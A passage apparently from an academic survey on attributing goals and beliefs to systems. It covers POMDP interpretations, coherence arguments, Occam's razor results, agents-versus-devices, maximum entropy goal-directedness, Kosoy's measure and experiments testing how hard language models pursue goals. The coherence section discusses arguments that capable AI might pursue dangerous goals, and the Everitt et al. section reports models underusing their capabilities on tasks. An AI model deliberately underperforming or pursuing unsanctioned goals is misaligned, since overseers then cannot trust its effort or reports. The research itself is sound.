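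We expect beliefs to change with experience, so an attribution that fits a system now should lead to one that fits it a step later. McGregor and colleagues prove that it does, but not by Bayes' rule alone, which revises probabilities using what a system has observed. The revision must also be made on the assumption that success has not happened yet, although the system has no information about that. They call this *value-laden filtering*.

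In their example, the system enters environment X if it succeeds at the first step, which has probability 0.9, and environment Y if it fails. Action A then brings success in X and action B brings success in Y, but the system's sensors cannot tell X from Y. The optimal choice is B, even though the system is probably in X, because a second success is worth nothing. If the system is in X, it has already succeeded, and if it is in Y, B brings success. Choosing A would give only a 0.9 probability of succeeding at least once. The optimal system therefore acts as though it were sure of being in Y.

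We can also describe this system without the unusual update. If we redefine success so that it can occur only once, nothing is left to gain in X. We can then say the system follows Bayes' rule, believes with probability 0.9 that it is in X, and chooses B because its choice matters only in Y. McGregor and colleagues prove that this conversion is always possible. The same behaviour therefore fits both a system that is certain it is in Y and one that thinks Y is unlikely.

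The updating rule can fail when a system has limited abilities. The standard example is the absent-minded driver, who must leave a motorway at the second of many identical exits but has no memory, and so never knows how many he has passed. All he can do is fix a probability *p* of continuing at each exit. He succeeds if he continues once and then turns off, which has probability

*p*(1 − *p*).

This is highest at *p* = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. If he always continued or always turned off, he would never succeed. Among drivers without memory, a random policy is uniquely optimal, so the link between unique goals and determinism no longer holds. A bacterium's random turns might have a unique goal for a similar reason, if we compared the bacterium only with equally limited organisms.

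Now suppose the driver has just passed the first exit. In the updated environment, turning off at the next exit brings success. A driver who turns off 99 per cent of the time could also have got this far and would now do much better than our driver, who still turns off only half the time. So although our driver was optimal for the original problem, he isn't optimal for the updated one, even among drivers without memory. McGregor and colleagues show that the updating rule does hold for any class of policies closed under splicing. That is, if two policies in the class could both have produced a given history, the class also contains a policy that follows one of them until that history occurs and the other afterwards. The driver would need a memory to switch policies in this way.

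### Reading beliefs off internal states

Looking inside a system might narrow down the many combinations of belief and goal that fit its behaviour. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) start from a machine whose internal state determines its output and changes with each input, and ask whether we can consistently interpret those states as beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. The decision-maker gets only indirect clues about the state of the world, influences that state by acting, and receives rewards that depend on the state and the action.

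An interpretation of the machine consists of a POMDP and a map ψ that assigns to each internal state *m* a probability distribution ψ(*m*) over the hidden states. It must meet two conditions:

- when an input moves the machine from *m* to *m*′, ψ(*m*′) must be what Bayes' rule gives for someone who believed ψ(*m*) and received that input;
- the output in state *m* must be the optimal action for someone who believes ψ(*m*).

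Their worked example comes from a problem with two hidden states that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number *m* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the hidden state is state 1. The machine follows Sondik's solution, outputting 1 when *m* is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise.

Suppose *m* is 0.5, so the output is 2. According to the POMDP, the next hidden state is state 1 with probability 0.45 and state 2 with probability 0.55. State 1 then produces the input "2" with probability 0.1, and state 2 produces it with probability 0.6. If that input arrives, Bayes' rule gives state 1 a probability of

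(0.45 × 0.1) / (0.45 × 0.1 + 0.55 × 0.6) = 0.12.

The machine's own transition rule also moves *m* to 0.12. A second "2" takes it to about 0.105, which is below the threshold, so the output switches to 1.

The conditions require the machine's beliefs to be consistent, but they may still be false. The hidden states and rewards need not exist anywhere outside the interpretation. A delivery drone with a mistaken map could meet both conditions, which is an advantage for anyone who wants a definition to allow for mistakes. (The free energy principle, which also treats internal states as beliefs, ties them to the system's actual surroundings.)

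This approach limits how a machine can be interpreted more than behaviour alone does, because the attributed beliefs have to follow the machine's internal changes step by step. But it still allows trivial goals. For any deterministic machine, we can posit a hidden state that is an exact copy of the machine's internal state, and a reward of 1 for whatever output the machine gives in that state. If we interpret each internal state as certainty about its copy, the beliefs update correctly and every output is uniquely optimal. This works even for Block's lookup-table machine. McGregor and colleagues note that interpretations of this general kind are not unique when they exist.

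### Theorems that start from preferences

Decision theory might seem to solve this problem, since the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supplies a utility function. A theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage also supplies the agent's probabilities. It starts from the agent's preferences between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world.

As McGregor and colleagues point out, both theorems start from preferences, but someone studying a robot knows only its behaviour. The robot does one thing in each situation, so we can't infer how it would rank lotteries or acts that it never faces. We can't infer a preference even from the choices it does make unless we also know its beliefs. Dennett broke this circle by asking what an animal ought to want.

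Even if we invented the missing preferences ourselves, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms would give us no reason to reject Shah's function *U*, because *U* also generates a complete ranking of lotteries that satisfies all four.

### Whether coherence requires goals

This gap between preferences and behaviour is at the centre of a dispute about advanced AI. According to *coherence arguments*, anyone who does not maximise expected utility follows a strategy that some other strategy beats. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a little for each swap. A trader can sell her one swap after another until she has the drink she started with and less money. Some people conclude that a highly capable AI would avoid such losses and so maximise expected utility, and that it would therefore pursue goals, perhaps dangerous ones.

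Shah rejects the step from coherence to goal-directedness. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that rewards each twitch. If every behaviour is compatible with coherence, then coherence can't imply goal-directedness unless twitching counts as goal-directed. Even paying to go round in a circle doesn't prove that someone is incoherent. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a round trip to Paris. The traveller ends up where she started with less money, but that may be what she wanted.

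Grace nevertheless disagrees with Shah's conclusion, because coherence arguments may permit a behaviour and still give a reason against it. Something that already wants things gets less of what it wants if its preferences conflict, so it has a reason to make them consistent. Levine adds that competition may also make consistent preferences more common, even if no agent reasons this way, because agents with exploitable preferences lose out to others.

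In *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is sound but argues that it misses a connection: when it is a good idea to model something as maximising expected utility, its behaviour will usually look goal-directed. The twitching robot is a poor candidate for such a model because we would have to know every twitch before we could write down the utility function.

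Neither reply refutes Shah's claim, because each adds a premise that does not follow from coherence. Grace assumes a system that already cares about something, and Fernandez assumes a utility function that is useful for prediction. These premises may well be true of advanced AI. If developers train a system by scoring the results it achieves, training will penalise it for going round in circles, even if some strange utility function would reward that. But the evidence for a goal then comes from the training. Allowing only utilities that depend on variables outside the system would also exclude the twitching robot, but the theorems do not contain that restriction either.

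### Why simplicity is not enough

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out trivial goals, even though they look contrived, once we allow that a system may be bad at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) divides an explanation of behaviour into a reward function *R*, which represents what the agent wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with an observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. Any reward function can be made compatible with any policy π by choosing a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π. More observation does not help identify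 the reward function, because the result already assumes that we know the whole policy.

Consider the man who goes to the barber. The ordinary explanation is that he wants a haircut and is reasonably good at getting what he wants. Three degenerate explanations fit his behaviour equally well:

- he wants nothing, and his planner produces these movements regardless;
- he wants to make exactly the movements he makes, and he is perfectly rational;
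- he wants to avoid exactly the movements he makes, and he always chooses the worst action available.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. A very short program can turn any compatible pair into π by applying the planner to the reward, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself. Each of the three degenerate pairs takes only a few extra instructions to build from π, so all three are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

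The ordinary explanation also has an opposite that is almost exactly as simple. It reverses the reward, so that the man wants to avoid a haircut, and the planner, so that he pursues the opposite of what he wants. The two reversals cancel out, so both explanations predict the same behaviour. An AI assistant that accepted the opposite explanation would try to stop him from getting a haircut.

The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language that expresses the ordinary explanation in a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the ordinary explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would count against it. Their main reason is that a full account of human planning must specify each bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers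 affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The conjecture is plausible, but the case against relying on simplicity doesn't need it, because the reversed explanation is just as simple as the ordinary one. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, choosing between them requires a *normative assumption*, one about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone cannot supply. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share such assumptions. Dennett's rule that an animal ought to want what it needs to survive and reproduce is one of them.

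## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

A goal can fit a behaviour perfectly and still be useless for predicting it. Dennett's test was successful prediction, but he did not quantify it.

Several researchers have measured how well a goal accounts for what a system did and compared the result with some alternative. They disagree about the alternative, which may be a simple rule linking inputs to outputs, a blind guess, or a set of policies drawn at random. The verdict in many hard cases depends on which one is used.

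### Inferring a goal from behaviour

These measures build on inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and a computer searches for a policy that maximises it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy, or a record of its behaviour, and searches for a reward that would explain it.

Suppose we watch a woman walk through a park with a café at the north gate and a bus stop at the south gate. At every junction she can go in four directions. We assume that she wants either coffee or the bus, that she takes the best direction with probability 0.9, and that she otherwise picks one of the other three at random. She goes north five times. If she wants coffee, the probability of this is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If she wants the bus, she has made the same mistake five times, which has probability (0.1/3)⁵, or about 0.00000004. If we thought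 the two goals equally likely at the start, then by Bayes' rule the café is now about 14 million times as likely as the bus stop to be her goal.

The calculation assumes that she wants to reach one of the two gates. If she were pacing in circles on the telephone, it would still select the gate that fitted her path better, even if neither fitted well. Inverse reinforcement learning infers which goal a system is optimising, whereas MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, set out to measure how far it is optimising any goal at all.

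The figure of 0.9 is an assumption too. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot reveal both what someone wants and how well she pursues it, so inverse reinforcement learning relies on assumptions about her competence. If those assumptions are strong enough, it can recover the goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite such a result by Amin and Singh. An observer who can design a system's surroundings and test it in each of them can in principle identify its goal, provided that the system sees everything relevant and maximises expected utility in all of them. Arghal and colleagues doubt that agents built on language models meet these conditions.

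### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) supplies the alternative that the park example lacks. It describes the same system in two ways. The device description gives a rule from inputs to outputs and doesn't mention goals. Under the agent description, the system does roughly what best serves some utility function. The paper then compares how probable the observed behaviour is under each description.

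Nobody knows in advance which rule or which goal to try, so they try many at once and take a weighted average, or mixture. If *y* is the record of outputs and *x* the record of inputs, the two mixtures are

*M*_d(*y* | *x*) = Σ *w*_d · *d*(*y* | *x*), summed over all devices *d*,

*M*_g(*y* | *x*) = Σ *w*_u · π_u(*y* | *x*), summed over all utility functions *u*.

The weights *w* say how plausible each rule or goal was before anyone saw the record, and they add up to 1 in each mixture. The policy π_u comes from inverse reinforcement learning. It takes one of the best actions for *u* with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Since we don't know how competent the system is, π_u averages over every value of ε from 0 to 1. If we start out thinking that "agent" and "device" are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

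*P*(agent | record) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid of walls, with four coloured balloons at fixed places. When the triangle is described as an agent, its goal is to reach one of the balloons. When it is described as a device, each move depends only on its last move and what is in the next square in that direction. There are 24 such combinations, each with four possible moves, so there are more than 10¹⁴ deterministic rules.

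The device mixture learns from the triangle's past moves, so a triangle that always reacts the same way to a given combination soon becomes easy to predict. The first time a combination comes up, the mixture gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move every time that combination returns, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7.

For each of six runs, the table gives each mixture's negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the mixture gave to the whole run. Lower numbers mean better predictions, and the difference between the two numbers determines the odds.

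| Run | Device | Agent | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Slow route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for a device |
| Switching goals partway | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
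| Moving at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

Blind guessing, which gives each move a probability of 1/4, provides a baseline for these numbers. Guessing has a log loss of 25 × ln 4, or about 34.7, over the 25 steps of the circling run, and the agent mixture did worse. Over the 100 steps of the random run, guessing has a log loss of about 138.6, and both mixtures did worse. The triangle is still classified as a device with probability 0.92, but only because there is no third option.

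The triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon, even though 36 would have been enough, gave much stronger evidence of agency than the one that went straight to a balloon. A simple rule such as "keep going" predicts most of a short, direct path. The balloon at the end of the slow route was hard to reach, and the triangle could not have got there by any simple reaction to the next square.

The result depends heavily on which kinds of agent are allowed. In the run with two goals, the triangle heads for one balloon, then turns and goes to another. Orseau and colleagues let the agent mixture change its goal at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1), and it predicts the behaviour much better than the device mixture does. If they require one goal throughout, the agent mixture's score rises from 30.30 to 92.14, where lower is better, and the device mixture predicts better. Similarly, one might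 say that the wall-follower wants to avoid walls, but that was not among the four permitted goals, so the strong result in favour of calling it a device comes partly from the set-up.

### Stones, thermostats and the choice of prior

Outside the grid, Orseau and colleagues reason informally about three of Dennett's examples. Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola when thrown, whereas Newton's laws predict the path directly, so the stone is a device. A thermostat is borderline, because "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The third is the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go program that came before AlphaZero. The network plays well even without searching ahead, only reacting to the board. Yet they count it as a strong candidate for the intentional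 stance, because a description of it as a device is mostly a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while the goal of winning at Go is easy to state.

These verdicts are much more sensible than "everything is an agent", but they depend on a judgement of what is simple, which comes from the prior weights.

The most general choice is a universal prior, which includes every computable rule and gives a weight of 2^(−ℓ) to a rule whose program is ℓ bits long. This prior almost erases the distinction between agents and devices. The device mixture already contains a program that takes any goal as input, works out the best actions and outputs them, because that program is itself a computable rule from inputs to outputs. If the program is *c* bits long, anything we can describe as an agent we can also describe as a device with at most *c* extra bits, so the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed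 about 2^*c* to 1. Similarly, we can describe any deterministic device as an agent with a trivial goal, using only a few extra bits. Even a very long record of behaviour therefore can't settle whether something is an agent, and the answer depends heavily on the programming language in which we measure length.

One remedy is a speed prior, which also penalizes a program for the time it takes to run. A device that imitates a planner is then penalized for the time it spends planning. The description of an agent avoids this penalty because it only has to name a goal, and the computation needed to find the optimal policy isn't counted. Orseau and colleagues recognize that this could make everything look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest counting the length of a goal twice, which gives a goal of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−2ℓ), though the theory gives no reason to count it twice rather than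 three times.

"Agents and Devices" treats its result as relative to an observer, and its subtitle calls it "a relative definition of agency". Similarly, an engineer and a householder can find different descriptions of the same thermostat useful. A probability of 0.99 that a system is an agent can therefore be interpreted only alongside the list of rules and goals used to calculate it.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

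MacDermott and colleagues drop the device and compare a goal with blind guessing. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, takes four steps:

1. Choose the decisions to explain, some variables that those decisions might affect, and a utility function *U* over these variables.
2. For every level of expected utility that some policy could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it.
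3. From this family, pick the policy that best predicts what the system does.
4. Subtract the score of a blind guess.

Entropy measures randomness. By taking the most random policy at each level, they assume nothing about the system beyond how well it does. For a single decision, these policies have the form

π_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(β · E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ exp(β · E[*U* | *d*′, *s*]), summed over all options *d*′,

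where *s* is what the system observes, *d* is the option it takes, and β stands for its competence. At β = 0 the policy is random. As β grows, it settles on the best option, and if β is negative, it prefers bad ones. The score of a policy π that chooses among *n* options is the highest value, over all β, of

E_π[ln π_β(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*)].

When there are several decisions, the score adds up these terms, and the expected utilities take later choices into account.

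Their example is a mouse in the middle of a short corridor, with cheese at the left end or the right end with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best predictor in the family also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, which happens when β = ln 2. The average logarithm of its predictions is

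0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

A blind guess gives ln(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so it scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

No score is negative, because β = 0 always does as well as guessing. The maximum is the sum of ln *n* over all decisions, and a system reaches it if its policy is the only optimal one. If a falling stone has only one possible output at each moment, its maximum is zero, because ln 1 = 0, and a goal adds nothing to our predictions. In the theorems about optimality, having only one possible output made the stone optimal for every goal.

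Multiplying a utility function by a constant, or adding a constant to it, does not change the score. This is sensible, because utilities have no natural unit. Brian Ziebart's version of inverse reinforcement learning, the older method from which MacDermott and colleagues adapted their measure, lacks this property because it in effect fixes β at 1. If we insert *U* into it, the average log-probability of the perfect mouse's choice is −0.13. If we insert 2*U*, it is −0.018, as though the mouse wanted the cheese more. Searching over β removes the problem, because doubling *U* halves the best β.

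### Keeping trivial goals out

Often we don't know which utility function to test. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of functions, such as every function of some chosen variables. The mouse example has only three functions to consider, since the mouse can prefer cheese, prefer no cheese, or be indifferent.

Allowing every utility function does not let the trivial goals back in, as long as the chosen variables exclude the system's own actions. "Do exactly what is done" is a goal about actions, so it can't be expressed as a utility function that depends only on where the cheese ends up. The measure also gives zero for any variables the system cannot affect. For example, if the twitching robot's movements never touch the cups on a table, it scores zero when we ask whether it is trying to move them.

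But this protection depends on which variables we choose. If we include the position of the robot's arm and allow a rich enough class of functions, a robot that twitches in a fixed pattern gets the highest possible score. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very informative. Any deterministic policy is perfectly directed at its own actions. To learn something about the model, we have to score it on something its text brings about, such as whether a program runs or a customer buys. And if we leave out the variable that a system's goal concerns, the system may score low even though it pursues that goal with great skill.

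*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes from such difficulties that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. This is right about the choice of variables, which researchers have to make without a calculation to settle it. But two researchers who agree on the variables, the class of utility functions and the environment should get the same score, so the score is not a matter of taste.

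MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's decisions can affect next week only through tomorrow's state, the system is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. We can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting the full week.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step, there is a 30 per cent chance that wind pushes the system an extra square up. Reaching the top right corner earns 10 points, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. They scored each policy twice, first for this reward and then for the best utility function over squares that a small neural network could find.

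In one experiment, the system moved at random in a fraction ε of its steps and made the best move in the rest. As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.8, the score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.001, and the score for the best utility function fell from 26.1 to 0.10. A good measure should fall in this way, since a system that moves mostly at random is barely pursuing a goal.

The other experiment used optimal policies but made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four.

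| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Every policy in this table is optimal, yet the score for the true reward roughly halves, with a slight rise at the end. If many policies do well at a task, doing well at it is weak evidence that a system was trying. The score in the last column stays high because the system always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the true reward does.

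In the first row, the best utility function found by the search scores lower than the true reward. This could not happen in an exact calculation if the true reward were among the functions considered, but the search can get stuck, so it gives only a lower bound on the highest possible score.

### Where the measure parts from ordinary judgement

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, the same as a mouse that always succeeds, because a large negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that such consistent failure is no accident. They add that anyone who dislikes it can give a minus sign to policies that do worse than chance. This fixes the score when the goal is known, but when it isn't, Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation is still a problem.

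The low scores for easy goals are also a problem. Someone who wants to stay on dry land and lives in the middle of a continent will succeed whatever she does. Her success is no evidence that she wants this, though she may want it very much. MacDermott and colleagues respond by treating the score as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides, so that a low score shows a lack of evidence rather than a lack of goals. This is reasonable, but it implies that the measure does not define what it is to have a goal.

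A person who dances to bring rain has a goal and acts on it, but her dancing has no effect on the weather, so her score for rain is zero. The measure depends on the real effects of an action, not on what the system believes those effects to be. It would treat a delivery drone with a badly mistaken map in much the same way.

The thermostat is the clearest false positive. If we score it on the room's temperature, each of its decisions may well be the only good one. It would then score 0.69 for every reading, as much as the perfect mouse. Scores also add up over decisions, so a thermostat that takes a reading every minute could reach almost 1,000 in a day. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the total as an amount of evidence, which grows as we see more decisions. A system with a higher total is therefore not necessarily more of an agent.

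Finally, the score depends on the situations a system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move may spend the rest of their time in different places and get very different scores. Computing the measure also requires access to the environment, to find out what other policies would have achieved there. This is easy for a mouse in a corridor, but for a corporation it would require rerunning the market with those other policies.

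### Comparing a policy with random ones

A third approach ignores how predictable a system is and asks how hard it would be to do as well by chance. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, proposes a measure of agency that comes in several versions, and the easiest to explain draws policies at random. Given a utility function *U*, let

*g*(π, *U*) = −log₂ Pr[EU(π′) ≥ EU(π)],

where π′ is the random policy. If one random policy in a thousand does at least as well as π, then *g* is about 10 bits.

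A deterministic mouse has four possible policies: go to the cheese, go away from it, always go left, or always go right. If we draw each with equal probability, a mouse that always gets the cheese scores log₂ 4, or 2 bits, because only one of the four policies does that well. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores zero for this goal, because every policy does at least as well. So the measure distinguishes success from consistent failure without any adjustment.

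To measure how much of an agent a system is, we find the utility function *U* that maximises *g* minus the Kolmogorov complexity of *U* in bits. The full measure also allows different beliefs and subtracts their complexity. Subtracting complexity is meant to exclude trivial goals, but it works only if we draw the random policies in the right way.

Suppose a system makes 5,000 yes-or-no decisions, following a policy that we could write as a program of 1,000 bits. If we drew policies by tossing a coin for each decision, the probability of matching the system's policy would be 1 in 2⁵⁰⁰⁰. The trivial goal of following that policy would then score 5,000 bits, minus about 1,000 for the length of its description, and the system would seem to have about 4,000 bits of agency whatever it did. Kosoy's solution is to draw simple policies more often, giving a program of ℓ bits a probability of about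 2^(−ℓ). The probability of drawing the system's policy is then about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the trivial goal scores at most about 1,000 bits before the subtraction and about zero after it. A goal has a positive final score only if it is much simpler than any policy that achieves it equally well.

This measure gives a stone or a thermostat a very low score, since a short program describes everything it does. Of the three measures, it treats trivial goals in the most principled way, because it doesn't depend on someone leaving out the right variables. Changing the programming language also shifts the score by no more than a constant.

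But the same limit applies to anything with a short program, including some very capable systems. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible game would take far too long to run, but it would score close to zero because it is not much longer than a statement of the rules and the aim. AlphaZero has a similar problem. It learned from its own games, so its training code, plus any random numbers used in training, is a fairly short description of the finished player. This happens because the measure counts a program's length but ignores its running time. Kosoy expects to replace it with a version for agents with limited computing power, which would have to count running time.

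Kosoy also disputes Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that behaviour cannot reveal a goal. A rock has no canonical utility function, but Kosoy expects the best-scoring function to become more nearly unique as a system becomes more of an agent. One precise version of this conjecture is false, though others may hold. Even a true version would not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the measure assumes that a system is good at getting what it wants. This is a normative assumption of the kind they said we need, though a fairly mild one.

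### The eight test cases

The table applies the two measures that researchers have used on actual behaviour. Orseau and colleagues discuss the stone and the thermostat, and the AlphaZero entry extends what they say about AlphaGo. The other entries follow from the definitions.

| System | Agents and devices | Maximum entropy goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | Device | Zero |
| Thermostat | Borderline | As high as possible for room temperature |
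| Bacterium | Probably a device | Low but positive for food |
| Sphex wasp | Device, once interrupted often enough | High if undisturbed, lower if interrupted |
| AlphaZero | Agent | High for winning |
| Corporation | Depends on the goals allowed | Nobody can run the comparison |
| Language model | Depends on the task | Uninformative for its text, informative for results |
| Human | Agent, if goals may change | High for the haircut |

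The bacterium is probably a device, because a rule about when to change direction predicts how often it turns, whereas a near-optimal food-seeker would make few wrong turns. The verdict on the wasp depends on what the observer does to her. If nobody touches the caterpillar, the goal of stocking the burrow predicts her behaviour well. Each time someone moves the caterpillar and she goes back to check the burrow, the goal predicts her behaviour less well and the rule predicts it better.

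### How hard language models try

For language models, researchers have mostly measured how far a model pursues a goal given in its instructions, instead of how well a goal predicts its behaviour. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures do not separate willingness from ability. A mouse that reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 whether it has poor eyesight or is not very hungry.

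They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. If *R* is performance on the task, then

GD = (*R* of the model − *R* of random actions) / (*R* at full use of its capabilities − *R* of random actions).

Suppose the task is to build a tall tower. Random actions produce 15 cm on average, the model builds 17 cm, and with full effort it could have built 18 cm. Its score is 2/3, because it achieved 2 cm of the 3 cm it could have gained over random actions. A clumsy model would score 1 if it built the tallest tower it could.

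The hard part is finding out what a model could have done. Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts and test the parts separately. In one task, a model has to build the highest tower it can with two blocks chosen from a set of three, four or five. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent, so it should average several measurements of each block. In a separate test, they ask the model only for the height of one block and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that estimates every block's height with errors of that size and picks the two that seem tallest. The simulated builder's average result is their estimate of how well the model would do if it fully used its capabilities.

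The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which now have newer successors. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full effort. Telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but did not close it.

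Two findings suggest that the score measures something real. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks and again, apart from the Gemini models, in a test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. This ranking also differed from their ranking by ability. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement on its own, but no better than the others when it had to plan the arrangement first, which lowered its score.

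The score measures something closer to diligence than to agency. A pocket calculator would get a perfect score because it always makes full use of its ability to add. A low score also doesn't show that a model lacks goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short or to finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early might be pursuing that aim very well, but the test covers only the goal in the prompt.

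Arghal and colleagues tested one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, on navigating mazes presented as text. Its moves got worse as the mazes got larger and had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to the maze's orientation.

The model was less consistent when Arghal and colleagues added a key to the maze. If a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67 per cent of the time. They conjecture that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. If so, a measure that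 tested only for the stated goal would count these moves as errors, even though a different goal predicts them fairly well.

Arghal and colleagues also tried to distinguish a lack of goal-directedness from a false belief, as the rain dancer example requires. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity before it began to reason. The reconstructed maps were blurred but usually placed the model and its goal near the right squares. The researchers then judged each move against the map instead of the real maze. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map. The researchers attribute a substantial share of the failures to poor information rather than to a lack of goal-directedness.

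That conclusion needs some care, because in an open maze two of the four directions are often equally good, so a fair number of the model's mistakes would count as correct by luck even on an inaccurate map. Overall, the model's moves also agreed better with the real maze (about 87 per cent) than with the reconstructed one (82.5 per cent). Arghal and colleagues suggest that this is because they reduced each blurred map to one position for the model and one for the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, agreement rose above that for the real maze, but this change also lets more moves count as correct.

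It is also unclear whether the model uses the map. In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a maze where the model or the goal was in a different position. Replacing a single layer at the points where the probe had read the map did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced every layer at once, either at the text of the maze or just before the model gave its move.

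## Agents as systems that would adapt if their actions had different effects

A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe as well as any plug. If the goal is to stop the water, no other shape would do better, so a test that looks only at what the rock does gives no reason to deny that it is an agent. Compression-based definitions, which measure how briefly a goal describes a behaviour, face this problem. But if the pipe had been wider, the rock would have been the same size, and the water would have flowed around it.

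In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this difference to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it knew that its customers cared more about cost. The rock is not an agent, however well it fits, because its size is not a response to the pipe.

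Kenton and colleagues turn Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons into an experiment. They change what a system's actions lead to and see whether its policy changes too, rather than asking which goal best predicts its behaviour. This lets them discount trivial goals. Changing the pipe would not change how the rock behaves, even though we can still say that the rock wants to be exactly the size it is.

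### Variables and the rules behind them

To describe the experiment in causal terms, Kenton and colleagues use structural causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Such a model has a set of variables and an equation for each, which fixes its value from its direct causes and some random noise. An intervention replaces an equation. For example, if *Y* normally depends on *X*, do(*Y* = 3) sets *Y* to 3 whatever *X* is. This can change the effects of *Y* but not its causes, just as forcing a barometer's needle down doesn't lower the air pressure and so doesn't bring rain.

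Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable, which they call *object-level*, with a *mechanism variable* that represents the rule governing it. They write mechanism variables with a tilde. If *X* is the square where a mouse ends up after trying to move across some ice, then *X̃* is how slippery the ice is. If *D* is the direction the mouse chooses, *D̃* is its decision rule, or policy.

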